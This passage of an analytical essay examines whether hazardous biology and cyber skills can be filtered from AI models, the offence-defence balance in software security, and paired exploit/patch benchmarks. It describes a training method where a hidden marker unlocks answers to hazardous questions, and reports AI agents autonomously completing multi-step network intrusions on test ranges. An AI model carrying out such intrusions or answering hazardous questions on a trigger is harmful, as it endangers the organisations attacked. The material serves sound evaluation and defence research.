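4. At the end, they set the reserved part to zero.

Unlabelled biology may still end up in the reserved part. In a smaller experiment, where Spanish stood in for biology and English for everything else, unlabelled Spanish text still mostly changed the part reserved for Spanish. This was an easier case than separating virology from weapons research, because the two languages share far fewer words than those fields do.

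Shilov and colleagues measured loss, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. They compared their method, confinement, with a filter that removed only biology articles and a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment articles. At any given level of performance on other subjects, confinement left the model worse at biology than either filter did. It needed about 5% more computing power to reach the same general performance.

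All three methods, even the filter that removed only biology articles, made the model worse than the unfiltered model at the neighbouring fields of medicine, chemistry and environmental topics. Confinement did more damage to these fields than this filter and less than the strict one. Some of what a model knows about medicine evidently comes from reading about biology. The experiment removed biology as a whole, so it provides little evidence on whether someone could remove only the dangerous part.

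Another approach keeps the hazardous sentences but marks them. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) scored each sentence in a collection of biology papers by whether its wording was closer to laboratory manipulation or to clinical medicine. They put a special marker before the roughly 40% of sentences closest to laboratory manipulation and continued training the model on the marked papers. Then they trained it to answer 2,000 hazardous questions when the marker was present and to refuse 500 of the same questions when it was absent, as it always is in the public service.

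On a 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy on hazardous biology fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below chance because refusals count as wrong answers. Virology accuracy fell only from 53.6% to 48.2%. Ordinary refusal training, without the marked answers, reduced accuracy on hazardous biology to 1.9% but roughly halved virology accuracy.

The method leaves the model's hazardous knowledge in place, although these figures look like the cleanest removal so far. With the marker supplied, the model scored 80.4% on hazardous biology, so the method reduced its willingness to answer without reducing its capability. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can distinguish hazardous questions from benign ones, which is useful to know but doesn't show whether hazardous knowledge can be removed while useful knowledge stays.

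Even that separation was partial. When Lee and colleagues mapped the model's internal representations of the questions in two dimensions, 43% of the virology questions fell inside the region that held 90% of the hazardous ones. The marked model still refused 33 of 166 virology questions, compared with 97 under ordinary refusal training. In a chat format, the general biology score fell from 89.6% to 66.4%, a larger drop than on virology, mostly because of refusals.

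Lee and colleagues also varied how many of the marked answers were correct. Across 24 training runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge refused more selectively, with a correlation of 0.54. If this holds up, a developer who removes the knowledge may also make the model worse at judging which requests to refuse.

### Viral proteins at several sizes

All the language models above learned from text, where one sentence can be relevant to several subjects. Protein language models, which biologists use to predict, for example, how a mutation will change a protein's function, learn from amino acid sequences. Each protein belongs to a known organism, so researchers can choose what to remove much more precisely.

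In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, while the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.1% of the data.

The effect of filtering grew with model size. Between the smallest and largest models, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering. With all viral proteins filtered out, it rose by 0.071, about 36% as much. On non-viral proteins, the gains were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231. Maiwald and colleagues note that other researchers have found the same trend in language models with up to 5 billion parameters. This is encouraging for separability because larger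 models might have been better able to infer the missing knowledge from what remained.

The results vary a lot around the average, though. At 3 billion parameters, the correlation on viral proteins was 0.124 lower with filtering than without. Most of this came from the retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, where the correlation was 0.342 lower. For the family that includes influenza, it was only 0.018 lower, so the filter would be of little use to an evaluator worried about pandemic flu. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so the exact differences between model sizes are uncertain.

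Filtering only some of the viral proteins from the training data of a 650-million-parameter model hardly changed its ability to predict the sequences of other viral families. So knowledge of one viral family seems to depend mainly on data about that family.

But dividing proteins into viral and non-viral doesn't separate harmful uses from beneficial ones. A vaccine developer needs to predict mutations in viral proteins just as much as someone trying to make a virus more dangerous, and the filter takes that ability away from both.

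### How close the benign tests are

These studies disagree about whether a model should keep its knowledge of virology. Li and colleagues and Lee and colleagues treat introductory virology as useful knowledge. Rathi and Radford include virology among the medical subjects that their filter is meant to remove. O'Brien and colleagues leave it out of their benign biology test, and Maiwald and colleagues target everything about viruses for removal. A method can therefore look more precise because its designers classed borderline cases as hazardous or left them out of the test.

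Broad averages make this worse. When Zephyr-7B lost all its virology knowledge, its MMLU average fell by only 1.5 points, because virology is one of the benchmark's 57 subjects. A developer who reported only the average could truthfully say that general knowledge was almost intact, even though a virologist would find the model useless.

A benign test also needs a starting score well above chance, so that any loss of knowledge can show up. When Li and colleagues removed physics from Zephyr-7B, its accuracy in mathematics fell only from 34.6% to 33.5%. This is weak evidence that the two subjects can be separated, because the model started less than ten points above guessing and had little mathematical knowledge to lose.

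An evaluator who wants to use such a result to set weights should therefore ask for scores in several subjects, ranging from closely to distantly related to the removed knowledge. For a filter on weapons-related virology, these might be vaccine design and diagnosis of viral disease, then bacteriology, then general biology. Each test should be hard enough to show a loss but easy enough that the unfiltered model does well. If scores fall only on the most closely related tests, the evaluator learns roughly how much useful knowledge a weight on the hazardous tasks would put at risk.

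### Facts, skills and finding flaws in software

The studies support fairly well the idea that facts about narrow topics can be removed cleanly, but give less support to the idea that general reasoning skill can't be. Removing knowledge of some viral families left knowledge of the others mostly intact, while removing all biology knowledge damaged medicine and chemistry. Li and colleagues argue that a model could lose its knowledge of historical bioweapons programmes without much effect on countermeasures work, though they didn't test that topic separately.

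O'Brien and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They gave their filtered models questions about hazardous biology along with a passage containing the answer, and the models did well. Filtering had removed facts but left the models able to use them. However, the questions were easy with the passage available, so they tested reading more than scientific reasoning.

The second half is mostly untested, because none of these studies tried to remove a reasoning skill. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but fails for tendencies such as toxicity. This limit may also apply to reasoning skills, because a model learns to follow the logic of a program from an enormous amount of ordinary code, whereas it can learn how a particular pathogen spreads from relatively few papers.

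This matters most for vulnerability discovery, where the dangerous ability looks much more like a skill than a set of facts. None of these studies removed a model's ability to find flaws in real software and then measured the effect on its other abilities, and there may not yet be a study that has.

The closest evidence comes from WMDP's security questions. About two thirds of them concern the stage of an attack in which someone looks for flaws and builds tools to exploit them, and many ask the model to interpret code. Removing this material from Yi-34B lowered its score by 17 points on the hazardous questions and by 38 on ordinary computer security. This fits the idea that skills are harder to separate, but Li and colleagues removed biology and security together, using a method that also damaged knowledge of closely related topics in law. Both models also started with low scores on the hazardous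 security questions, so neither had much skill to lose.

Lee and colleagues later applied their marking method to security, where it kept more useful knowledge than the alternatives at the same level of accuracy on hazardous questions. To get this result, they had to add almost 3,000 benign security questions to the training, because harmless and hazardous knowledge are closer together in security than in biology and the model would otherwise have refused too much. Their tests were also multiple-choice, and answering a question about code is very different from finding an unknown flaw in a browser.

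A direct test would be to train two models on the same data, except that one gets no exploit write-ups or vulnerability reports, and compare them on finding flaws, writing attacks and ordinary debugging. If only attack-writing got worse, evaluators could weight it heavily without penalising useful work. If flaw-finding also got worse but debugging didn't, they would have reason to treat flaw-finding as a skill separate from debugging. If none of the three got worse, the ability to find flaws and write attacks probably comes from ordinary code, and no filter could remove it and leave the model competent at programming. The experiment would be expensive because the models would have to be large enough to find real flaws.

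## Estimating whether attackers or defenders gain more from a shared skill

When nobody can separate a harmful skill from a useful one, the weight it deserves depends partly on the offence-defence balance, that is, whether an advance helps attackers more than defenders. In software, the balance depends above all on how many flaws defenders repair out of those they find.

### From armies to software

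The idea comes from military studies. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that when attack is easier than defence, countries feel more threatened by one another and have more reason to strike first. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker needs $3 million of troops to overcome a defender's $1 million, the ratio is 3, and defence has the advantage.

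Security researchers later applied the idea to computer networks, where territory makes little sense as a measure of success, so they had to choose another, such as money stolen or systems disrupted. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that people commonly believe attackers have the advantage in this domain, though scholars don't agree. He adds that how AI will shift the balance matters more than where it stands now. The same goes for a task weight, because a new model could help defenders more even if attackers have the advantage in software overall.

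### What happens when both sides invest more

A tool that finds flaws twice as fast has much the same effect as doubling the number of people looking for them. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, therefore asked what happens when attackers and defenders both increase their effort. One of their models concerns zero-days, which are flaws that a program's developers and users don't know about. The program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. The defender repairs everything it finds, and the two searches are independent. On average, the attacker is left with

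Z = A × (N − D) / N

usable flaws. With 100 flaws in total, Z is 9 if each side finds 10, 25 if each finds 50, and 9 again if each finds 90. When both sides search a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use almost everything it finds. When both search a lot, the defender has already repaired most of what the attacker finds. More effort on both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later.

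Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. A small defending army leaves gaps that an invader can break through, while a large enough one can hold the whole border. Before the Second World War, France's Maginot Line fortifications did not extend along the Belgian border, and Germany's plan exploited the gap. Cost was a significant reason France left it open, so doubling both countries' resources might well have helped France more.

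They give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern:

1. A defender who fully covers a point can stop attacks there.
2. With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
3. With less investment, the attacker can find points where the defender is weak.
4. The attack as a whole succeeds to a meaningful degree if it succeeds at any point, and fails if it fails at all of them.

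Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition, because interceptors interfere with one another, so adding missiles on both sides helps the attacker. Software flaws can meet it because a program has a finite number of them. Phishing is a harder case, since there is no obvious limit to the number of ways to deceive an employee.

The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. Lohn expects AI to produce more code, and more complex code, that defenders will have to protect. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defenders would clearly have the advantage in the long run if they could find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appeared.

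### When shared knowledge helps defenders

The assumption that defenders repair everything they find is a strong one. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when defenders can act on what they learn. The paper is about whether researchers should publish AI work that others could misuse, but most of the factors it considers apply equally to a skill that a model gives its users.

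To estimate what attackers gain, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or from each other, and whether they could understand and apply it. They place the attackers who gain most in a "Goldilocks zone", where people are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. An intelligence agency may gain little from a published attack that its own staff could have written. A beginner may gain a lot from an attack published as ready-to-run code but nothing from one published as a technical paper.

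Defenders gain less if they already had the knowledge or can't apply it. Their gain also depends on how many people start working on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how costly it is to spread.

Shevlane and Dafoe use the availability and cost of solutions to explain why fields differ. Developers can often repair a software flaw within weeks and send the repair to users over the internet. Flaws in physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which are useful, and to change the locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Defenders against nuclear weapons have hardly any solution to share, because knowing how to build a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Some viruses are also very hard to vaccinate against,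 which is one reason biology may favour attackers.

They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Many misuses of AI exploit social habits, which can't be patched like software. Criminals had already used a cloned voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, and people can't easily stop relying on voices to recognise one another. They were writing in 2020, though, and their examples were mostly text and voice generators. For a model that finds flaws in software, their comparison of fields is more favourable to defenders, provided users install the patches.

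### A hundred flaws

A small model shows how much depends on repair. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A program has 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders use the same AI model, and each side finds any given flaw with probability p, independently of the other. Defenders repair a share r of the flaws they find. Attackers can use a flaw if they have found it and defenders haven't repaired it, so on average they have

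Z = 100 · p · (1 − r · p)

usable flaws. If r = 1, this is Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula with equal effort on both sides.

| Chance of finding each flaw (p) | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find (r = 1) | Usable flaws if they repair half (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 49.5 |

With full repair, attackers gain when p rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and lose when it rises from 0.5 to 0.9. With half repair, they gain from both increases. In general, Z rises with p until p = 1/(2r), then falls. If r is 0.5 or less, p cannot exceed that value, so every improvement in flaw-finding leaves attackers with more flaws to use.

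When a new model raises p from p₀ to p₁, attackers end up with fewer usable flaws only if

r · (p₀ + p₁) > 1

For a rise from 0.5 to 0.9, defenders gain only if they repair more than 71% of what they find. For a rise from 0.2 to 0.5, they would have to repair 143%, which is impossible, so attackers gain even if defenders repair everything they find.

Suppose an evaluator gives flaw-finding a task weight of 2, and a new model's success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The risk-weighted score goes up by 0.8 whatever r is. If the success rate approximates the share of real flaws that each side finds, attackers lose 16 usable flaws when r = 1 and gain 12 when r = 0.5. So whether attackers gain or lose from the skill depends on r, which no test of the model measures. A test can show whether the model writes good patches, but not whether a maintainer has time to review them or a customer will install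 them.

The result also depends on the two sides finding flaws independently. Let c be the chance that defenders also find a flaw that attackers have found. Then Z = 100 · p · (1 − r · c), and independence means c = p. In practice, some flaws are easier to find than others, and both sides tend to find the easy ones. If each side finds each flaw in the easier half with probability 0.9 and each flaw in the harder half with probability 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but with full repair attackers have only 9 usable flaws instead of 25.

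Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimised tools might find the same flaws more often than people do, which would help defenders. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) raise the possibility in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* that attackers and defenders could instead find different flaws in the same program, because AI output is partly random. An evaluator could test this by running one model many times on the same code and counting how often it finds the same flaws. Even if both sides find exactly the same flaws, attackers can gain when defenders don't repair them all. If defenders repair half, attackers go from 25 usable flaws to 45 when p rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

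### Defenders who are slow to update

Attackers can use a flaw against an organisation until a developer writes a patch and the organisation installs it. Lohn notes that installing patches has often taken much longer than writing them, because an update can interrupt a service or break something else. He therefore thinks AI could help defenders more by speeding up the testing of updates than by writing them faster. Guo and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for hospital systems to deploy a fix. In the meantime, attackers can study the patch to find the flaw it repairs, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it.

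So r differs greatly between organisations. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) call those that depend on old software, have too few security staff and are slow to install patches "trailing-edge organizations". They object that models like Garfinkel and Dafoe's are built on the assumption that defenders will invest in response to a threat, which many companies don't do. According to UK government figures they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

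As a rough illustration, suppose that only the businesses with such a policy install updates in time. Even if developers repaired every flaw they found, r would then average 0.32 across UK businesses in those two weeks. Attackers would have about 19 usable flaws at p = 0.2, 42 at p = 0.5 and 64 at p = 0.9.

Murphy and Stone also argue that many of these companies have been safe only because skilled attackers are scarce. In the economic model that Guo and colleagues use, an attack is worth making when

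q · V > C

where q is its chance of success, V is what the attacker would gain and C is what the attack costs. If a gang could get $20,000 from a small company and has a 10% chance of success, the attack is worth $2,000. The gang will leave the company alone if the attack takes $5,000 of skilled labour, but not if AI can do it for $500. The company is then in more danger even though its software has no new flaws and q hasn't changed. Counting usable flaws would miss this entirely.

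Murphy and Stone therefore expect a surge of attacks on such companies, which they think will probably spend more on security only after serious damage. This is a prediction based on costs and habits, but the argument about costs seems sound.

Lohn is more hopeful about small organisations. He thinks AI could help them most, because much of their security work is long and tedious rather than difficult, and large companies already have skilled teams to do it. An AI agent could carry out many of the instructions in one US government guide to securing information systems, which is almost 500 pages long. The disagreement is mostly about whether small organisations would use such tools. They may sometimes be protected even if they don't, since Murphy and Stone accept that security spending by companies such as Apple and Google partly protects their customers too.

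An evaluator who considers only large technology companies could wrongly conclude that defenders gain more. Suppose half of the possible harm would fall on organisations with a repair rate of r = 0.95 and half on organisations with r = 0.3. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the number of usable flaws falls from 26 to 13 for the first half but rises from 43 to 66 for the second, so the average rises from 34 to 39. The balance depends on the average repair rate weighted by possible harm, and a hospital that runs old software may count for a lot in that average.

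### Forecasts for security as a whole

Guo and colleagues predict that AI will help attackers more in the short term. They list defensive skills that attackers can reuse. For example, an agent that installs patches automatically could also install malware. They also argue that attackers can tolerate more mistakes. An attacker whose AI agent fails to break into one network can try again or move on to another. But a single missed intrusion or faulty patch may cause serious damage, so defenders have to check their AI's work and adopt AI more slowly.

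They think defenders may catch up later, as AI helps them write patches, find flaws before release and prove mathematically that some programs are secure. Writing in 2025, they found that AI was not yet widely used to repair flaws, and they knew of no specific work on using it to deploy patches. Their short-term forecast therefore partly reflects tools that have since improved. Their argument about tolerance for mistakes doesn't depend on the quality of the 2025 tools and still looks strong.

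Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage, nine that defenders do, and 48 claims about the nature of cyber conflict, then considered how AI might change each. For example, attackers choose when and whom to strike, but defenders can watch their own networks and give their AI more computing power than an intruder can safely use inside those networks. He concluded that cyber conflict has too many aspects for a single answer about which side AI will favor.

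The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, also leaves the question open. It warns that work on defensive AI can speed up offence, and that the resulting shift in the balance between them can be hard to predict. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that some capabilities may inherently favour offence. If so, defenders could lose even with better models than the attackers have, which would weaken the case for relying on defenders to stay ahead.

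### Whether a skill has a balance at all

One objection is that the balance isn't a property of a technology. In the model above, the same skill helps attackers against one organisation and defenders at another. Lohn adds that people use the term for different outcomes, including the likelihood of conflict, each side's spending, the damage from attacks, and the inconvenience of security. An advance could reduce the damage while making defence more expensive. He doubts that a single definition is possible or even desirable. In military studies, Blagden (2021) also asks, in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, whether there is a meaningful balance that substantially affects the likelihood and severity of war.

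This is a good reason to distrust a claim that "AI favours attackers", but it is a weaker objection to narrower estimates, such as how a particular skill affects attacks on particular defenders over a particular period. Garfinkel and Dafoe already define a balance relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors, and Glaser and Kaufmann argued that critics had exaggerated how hard it is to measure. General schemes are less ready for use. For example, *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) offers a taxonomy of relevant factors but leaves the task of making them measurable to future research.

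*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) is the best example of a narrow estimate. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large US organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. Mosk followed 13 of them, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and compared them mainly with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's rules exclude. He used public records of which flaws firms disclosed, who found them and whether attackers exploited them.

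Compared with the Chinese firms, firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and vendors took no longer than before to fix reported flaws. The share of these flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch. The chance that attackers were already exploiting a flaw when it became public fell by about 70%.

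These falls are less impressive than they look, because the number of exploited flaws didn't change. If attackers exploit 14 flaws out of 1,000 and then 14 out of 2,800, the share falls from 1.4% to 0.5%, but the attackers have lost nothing. Mosk's results are good evidence that the extra disclosures didn't help attackers, at least in the first few months, but weaker evidence that the programme stopped attackers from using flaws they would otherwise have used.

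Mosk's results are also limited because Anthropic chose the firms and China has different disclosure rules, though he found no sign that Chinese disclosure practices changed around the launch. He could see when a vendor released a fix but not whether customers installed it. His results therefore provide little evidence about trailing-edge organisations, even those that run these vendors' software.

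Perhaps most importantly, Anthropic did not offer the model to the public. In the illustration, p therefore rises only for defenders, which reduces the number of usable flaws at any repair rate above zero. If defenders go from 0.5 to 0.9 while attackers stay at 0.5, the number falls from 25 to 5 with full repair and from 37.5 to 27.5 with half repair. If attackers also get the model and rise to 0.9, the number falls only to 9 with full repair and rises to 49.5 with half repair.

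Mosk's estimate could therefore support a lower weight on flaw-finding for a model that only large software vendors can use. That weight would be wrong for a public release, where attackers would also get better at finding flaws and the repair rate could determine which side gains more.

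## Vulnerability discovery: testing attack and repair on the same code

Getting better at finding flaws can leave attackers with fewer to exploit, but only if defenders repair enough of the flaws they find. Most security tests measure attack but not repair. An evaluator can measure both with paired tasks, in which a model gets the same vulnerable program twice, once to exploit and once to repair. Because both tasks use the same program and flaw, a gap between the two scores can't come from one set of programs being harder.

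### Building a pair from one flaw

In *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) built such pairs from 40 real flaws in 25 open-source systems. The flaws came from bug bounty programmes, in which organisations pay outsiders to report flaws, and the awards ranged from $10 to $30,485.

One flaw was in Lunary, a platform for AI developers. When a user asked to delete a project, the code didn't check whether the project belonged to that user's organisation. Anyone with an account and the project's ID could therefore delete another organisation's project. The repair added one condition to the line of code that deletes projects.

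To turn a flaw like this into paired tasks, researchers take five steps:

1. They set up one running copy of the program with the flaw and another without it.
2. They write an attack that uses the flaw, and a check that the attack worked (for Lunary, that the other user's project is gone).
3. They write tests of the program's normal functions, such as logging in and registering users.
4. In the Exploit task, they describe the flaw to an AI agent and ask for an attack. It passes if it works on the flawed copy and fails on the repaired one.
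5. In the Patch task, they describe the flaw and ask for a repair. It passes if the researchers' own attack now fails and the normal functions still work.

BountyBench also has a Detect task, in which the agent has to find a flaw without being given a description of it. To pass, it must write an attack that works on the current program and fails on at least one repaired copy, or an attack that does visible damage, such as making the server unavailable.

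Finding flaws is ordinary defensive work, but Detect measures it by requiring an attack. An agent that pointed to the faulty line in Lunary and explained the missing check would get no credit, even though a maintainer would need little more to fix the flaw. If an evaluator counted Detect as defence because of its name, the defence score would therefore partly measure skill at attack.

Zhang and colleagues had a good reason for this rule, since a working attack proves that the flaw exists, while a written report can be wrong and takes an expert's time to check. A better suite could score finding and exploiting flaws separately, by comparing the agent's explanation with a list of known flaws and then asking for an attack. The comparison would miss real flaws that aren't on the list, but the separate scores would show how much of a low Detect score comes from failing to find flaws and how much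 from failing to exploit them.

### BountyBench's results

The results are from 2025 and say little about what current models can do, but they are still useful for seeing how paired scores behave. These are the success rates of four of the eight agents, with up to three attempts at each task:

| Model and the software running it | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-high in OpenAI's Codex CLI | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
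| o3-high in the researchers' own agent | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Anthropic's Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the researchers' own agent | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |

In Codex CLI, o3-high was almost twice as good at repair as at attack. In the researchers' simpler agent, which could only run terminal commands, the same model was about equally good at both. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Codex CLI and Claude Code did better at repair because they have special tools for reading and editing code, which don't necessarily help with attacks. If so, the advantage at repair came largely from the software around the model. An attacker could run the model with different software, so evaluators shouldn't treat this advantage as a fixed property of the model.

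Refusals may also have widened the gap. Codex CLI with o3-high refused 14.1% of the time. If most of those refusals were on attack tasks, its Exploit score understates its ability to exploit vulnerabilities.

Of the 40 flaws, the agent exploited 19 (47.5%) and repaired 36 (90%), so it must have done both for at least 15 and exploited at most four that it could not repair. Evaluators should report this overlap directly, because a flaw that a model can exploit but not repair is more worrying than one where it can do both.

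The 90% also overstates how well the agent could defend a program by itself, because in the Patch task it is told what the flaw is. In Detect, it found and exploited only five of the 40 flaws. If it repaired those five at its usual rate, it would have fixed four or five, about as many as it exploited. The large defensive lead therefore exists only when somebody else has already found the flaw. The agent may have noticed other flaws that it couldn't exploit, but we can't tell under the Detect rule.

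Zhang and colleagues also added up the bounties for the tasks each agent completed, which in effect weights each task by its bounty. Across all eight agents, the totals were $69,508 for Patch and $9,700 for Detect. But a bounty reflects what an organisation will pay to have a flaw reported or fixed, not how much harm an attack could do. Zhang and colleagues put no dollar value on Exploit because that harm is harder to quantify.

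### Why a repair is harder to score than an attack

An exploit has clearly worked if it opens a file that should be locked. A repair is harder to verify, because it may stop that exploit but leave a slightly different attack open, or stop it only by disabling the feature. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a file server that lets users read files outside a shared folder. An attacker needs only one part of the program with this flaw, while a defender has to find and fix every such part without turning off downloads, which the server exists to provide.

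A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose the same flaw occurs in k places, and a model succeeds at each place with probability s, independently of the others, whether it is attacking or repairing. Then

chance that at least one attack works = 1 − (1 − s)^k

chance that it repairs every place = s^k

With k = 5 and s = 0.5, the model succeeds as an attacker 97% of the time and as a defender 3% of the time. With s = 0.9, it succeeds as an attacker almost always and as a defender 59% of the time. The model is equally skilled in both roles at each place, so the whole gap exists because an attacker needs one success and a defender needs five. This is a real disadvantage for defenders, but a lower repair score isn't by itself evidence that a model is worse at repairing code than at attacking it.

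CWE-bench scores repair under demanding conditions. It has 250 tasks covering 185 types of weakness in eight programming languages. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues took real open-source programs and inserted new flaws, so that models couldn't rely on remembering a published fix. The agent has an hour and gets a description of what an attacker might try to do, but doesn't know what the flaws are, where they are or how many there are. Its result is

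R = S × F

where S is 1 if the repaired program blocks the researchers' attacks and F is 1 if its normal functions still work. Otherwise each is 0, so an agent that makes a program safe by breaking it gets nothing.

The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 67.1% of the time on a first attempt and passed 79.2% of the tasks at least once in four attempts. Together, the 11 agents solved 230 of the 250 tasks.

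Retries help a defender less than an attacker. An attacker can see which of four exploits worked, but a defender can't tell which of four candidate repairs are sound without tests about as thorough as the benchmark's own. The first-attempt rate is therefore the better guide to how useful Opus 5.5 is to a defender without such tests. For the same reason, because BountyBench allows three attempts, its Patch scores are probably more inflated than its Exploit scores.

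CWE-bench lacks a matching attack task. GPT-6 Astra passed 64.2% of CWE-bench tasks on a first attempt and got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but this doesn't show that Astra is better at attack than at repair, because the benchmarks use different programs and rules, and CWE-bench counts refusals as failures. CWE-bench's inserted flaws would make good paired tasks, since the researchers have already written an attack for each one.

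### A contest with both roles at once

In BountyBench, nobody attacks while the agent makes repairs. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues came closer to real conditions by running 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform for practising hacking. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines. Each team had one AI agent defending its own machine and another attacking its opponent's. All the agents ran Claude Sonnet 4.

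Defenders seemed to do much better than attackers. Of the 46 teams, 54.3% repaired at least one flaw on their own machine, while 28.3% broke into their opponent's. If the true rates were equal, a difference this large would arise only about 2% of the time.

The defenders' lead disappeared when Balassone and colleagues applied stricter criteria for a successful defense. Only 23.9% repaired a flaw and kept their services running throughout. Some agents had cut off access by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login. Only 15.2% repaired a flaw, kept their services running and kept the opponent out. Neither figure differs significantly from the 28.3% of teams that broke in.

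That doesn't establish that the two sides were equal. With only 46 teams, the data for the strictest rule are compatible with anything from a lead of about 4 percentage points for defenders to one of 30 for attackers. The comparison also applied stricter standards to defence but not to attack. Six teams captured the first of two hidden files that prove a successful intrusion, and one took full control of the opposing machine. That 2% rate of full control is lower than the defenders' success rate under even the strictest rule.

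The result therefore depends on what counts as success for each side. In this study, defenders also had full administrative access to their machines, while attackers started with only a network address and had little time for a long intrusion. The study is best read as a warning against holding one side to a weaker standard than the other. A suite could avoid this by judging both sides by consequences, such as whether customer data leaks and whether customers can still use the service.

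### Attack tests with no one defending

Tests of attack have become much more demanding. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could exploit 898 real flaws. With a two-hour limit and standard defences switched off, Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them (17%) and GPT-5.5 exploited 120 (13%). Switching those defences on reduced success substantially, but not to zero. A few months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

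AISI's simulated company networks test whether a model can carry out a whole intrusion. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a weakly defended network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers a much harder network. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it every time, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

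The models had to gain administrative control of the part of the network that held a fictional company's research, starting without any of the company's passwords. They devised their own techniques, forming hypotheses about how the defences worked and building tools to test those hypotheses. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

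This is strong evidence that the models can carry out long attacks unaided, but weaker evidence about what would happen if they attacked a well-run company. The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI responded to alarms. AISI had to turn off a Windows feature that protects passwords, because it worked badly with the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models skip the first stage of the intrusion by posing as machines inside the network. Fifteen hours would give a good security team plenty of time to notice something, though many companies don't have such a team.

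RAND found that attacks also require much less expertise than they did in 2025. In its earlier study, participants had eight hours to solve hacking challenges with the help of August 2025 chatbots. The chatbots gave no statistically significant uplift, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple instructions that showed no real security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process froze.

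The researchers ran the agent themselves, so the experiment didn't directly measure how novices would do with it. But the agent needed so little help that it seems reasonable to conclude, as they do, that anyone who can install Claude Code could probably solve these challenges.

Sperisen and colleagues warn that tests of attack alone leave out the help AI gives defenders, which may offset some of the danger. A risk-weighted score built from these challenges would have jumped by the same amount between August 2025 and April 2026 even if defenders had improved faster than attackers. The researchers call for tests with active defenders who can detect an intrusion and respond. These would be expensive, and the results would depend on the defenders' skill, so evaluators would need to run the same model against weak and strong defenders.

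### Flaws found, repaired and exploited

Outside the laboratory, people are finding far more flaws than before. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck, a security firm that tracks which flaws attackers use, counts 93,450 new entries in the main public catalogue of software flaws by 9 November 2026. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that the total had passed 100,000 by the middle of the month, more than twice the figure for 2025. The share that attackers exploited had stayed near 1.4%.

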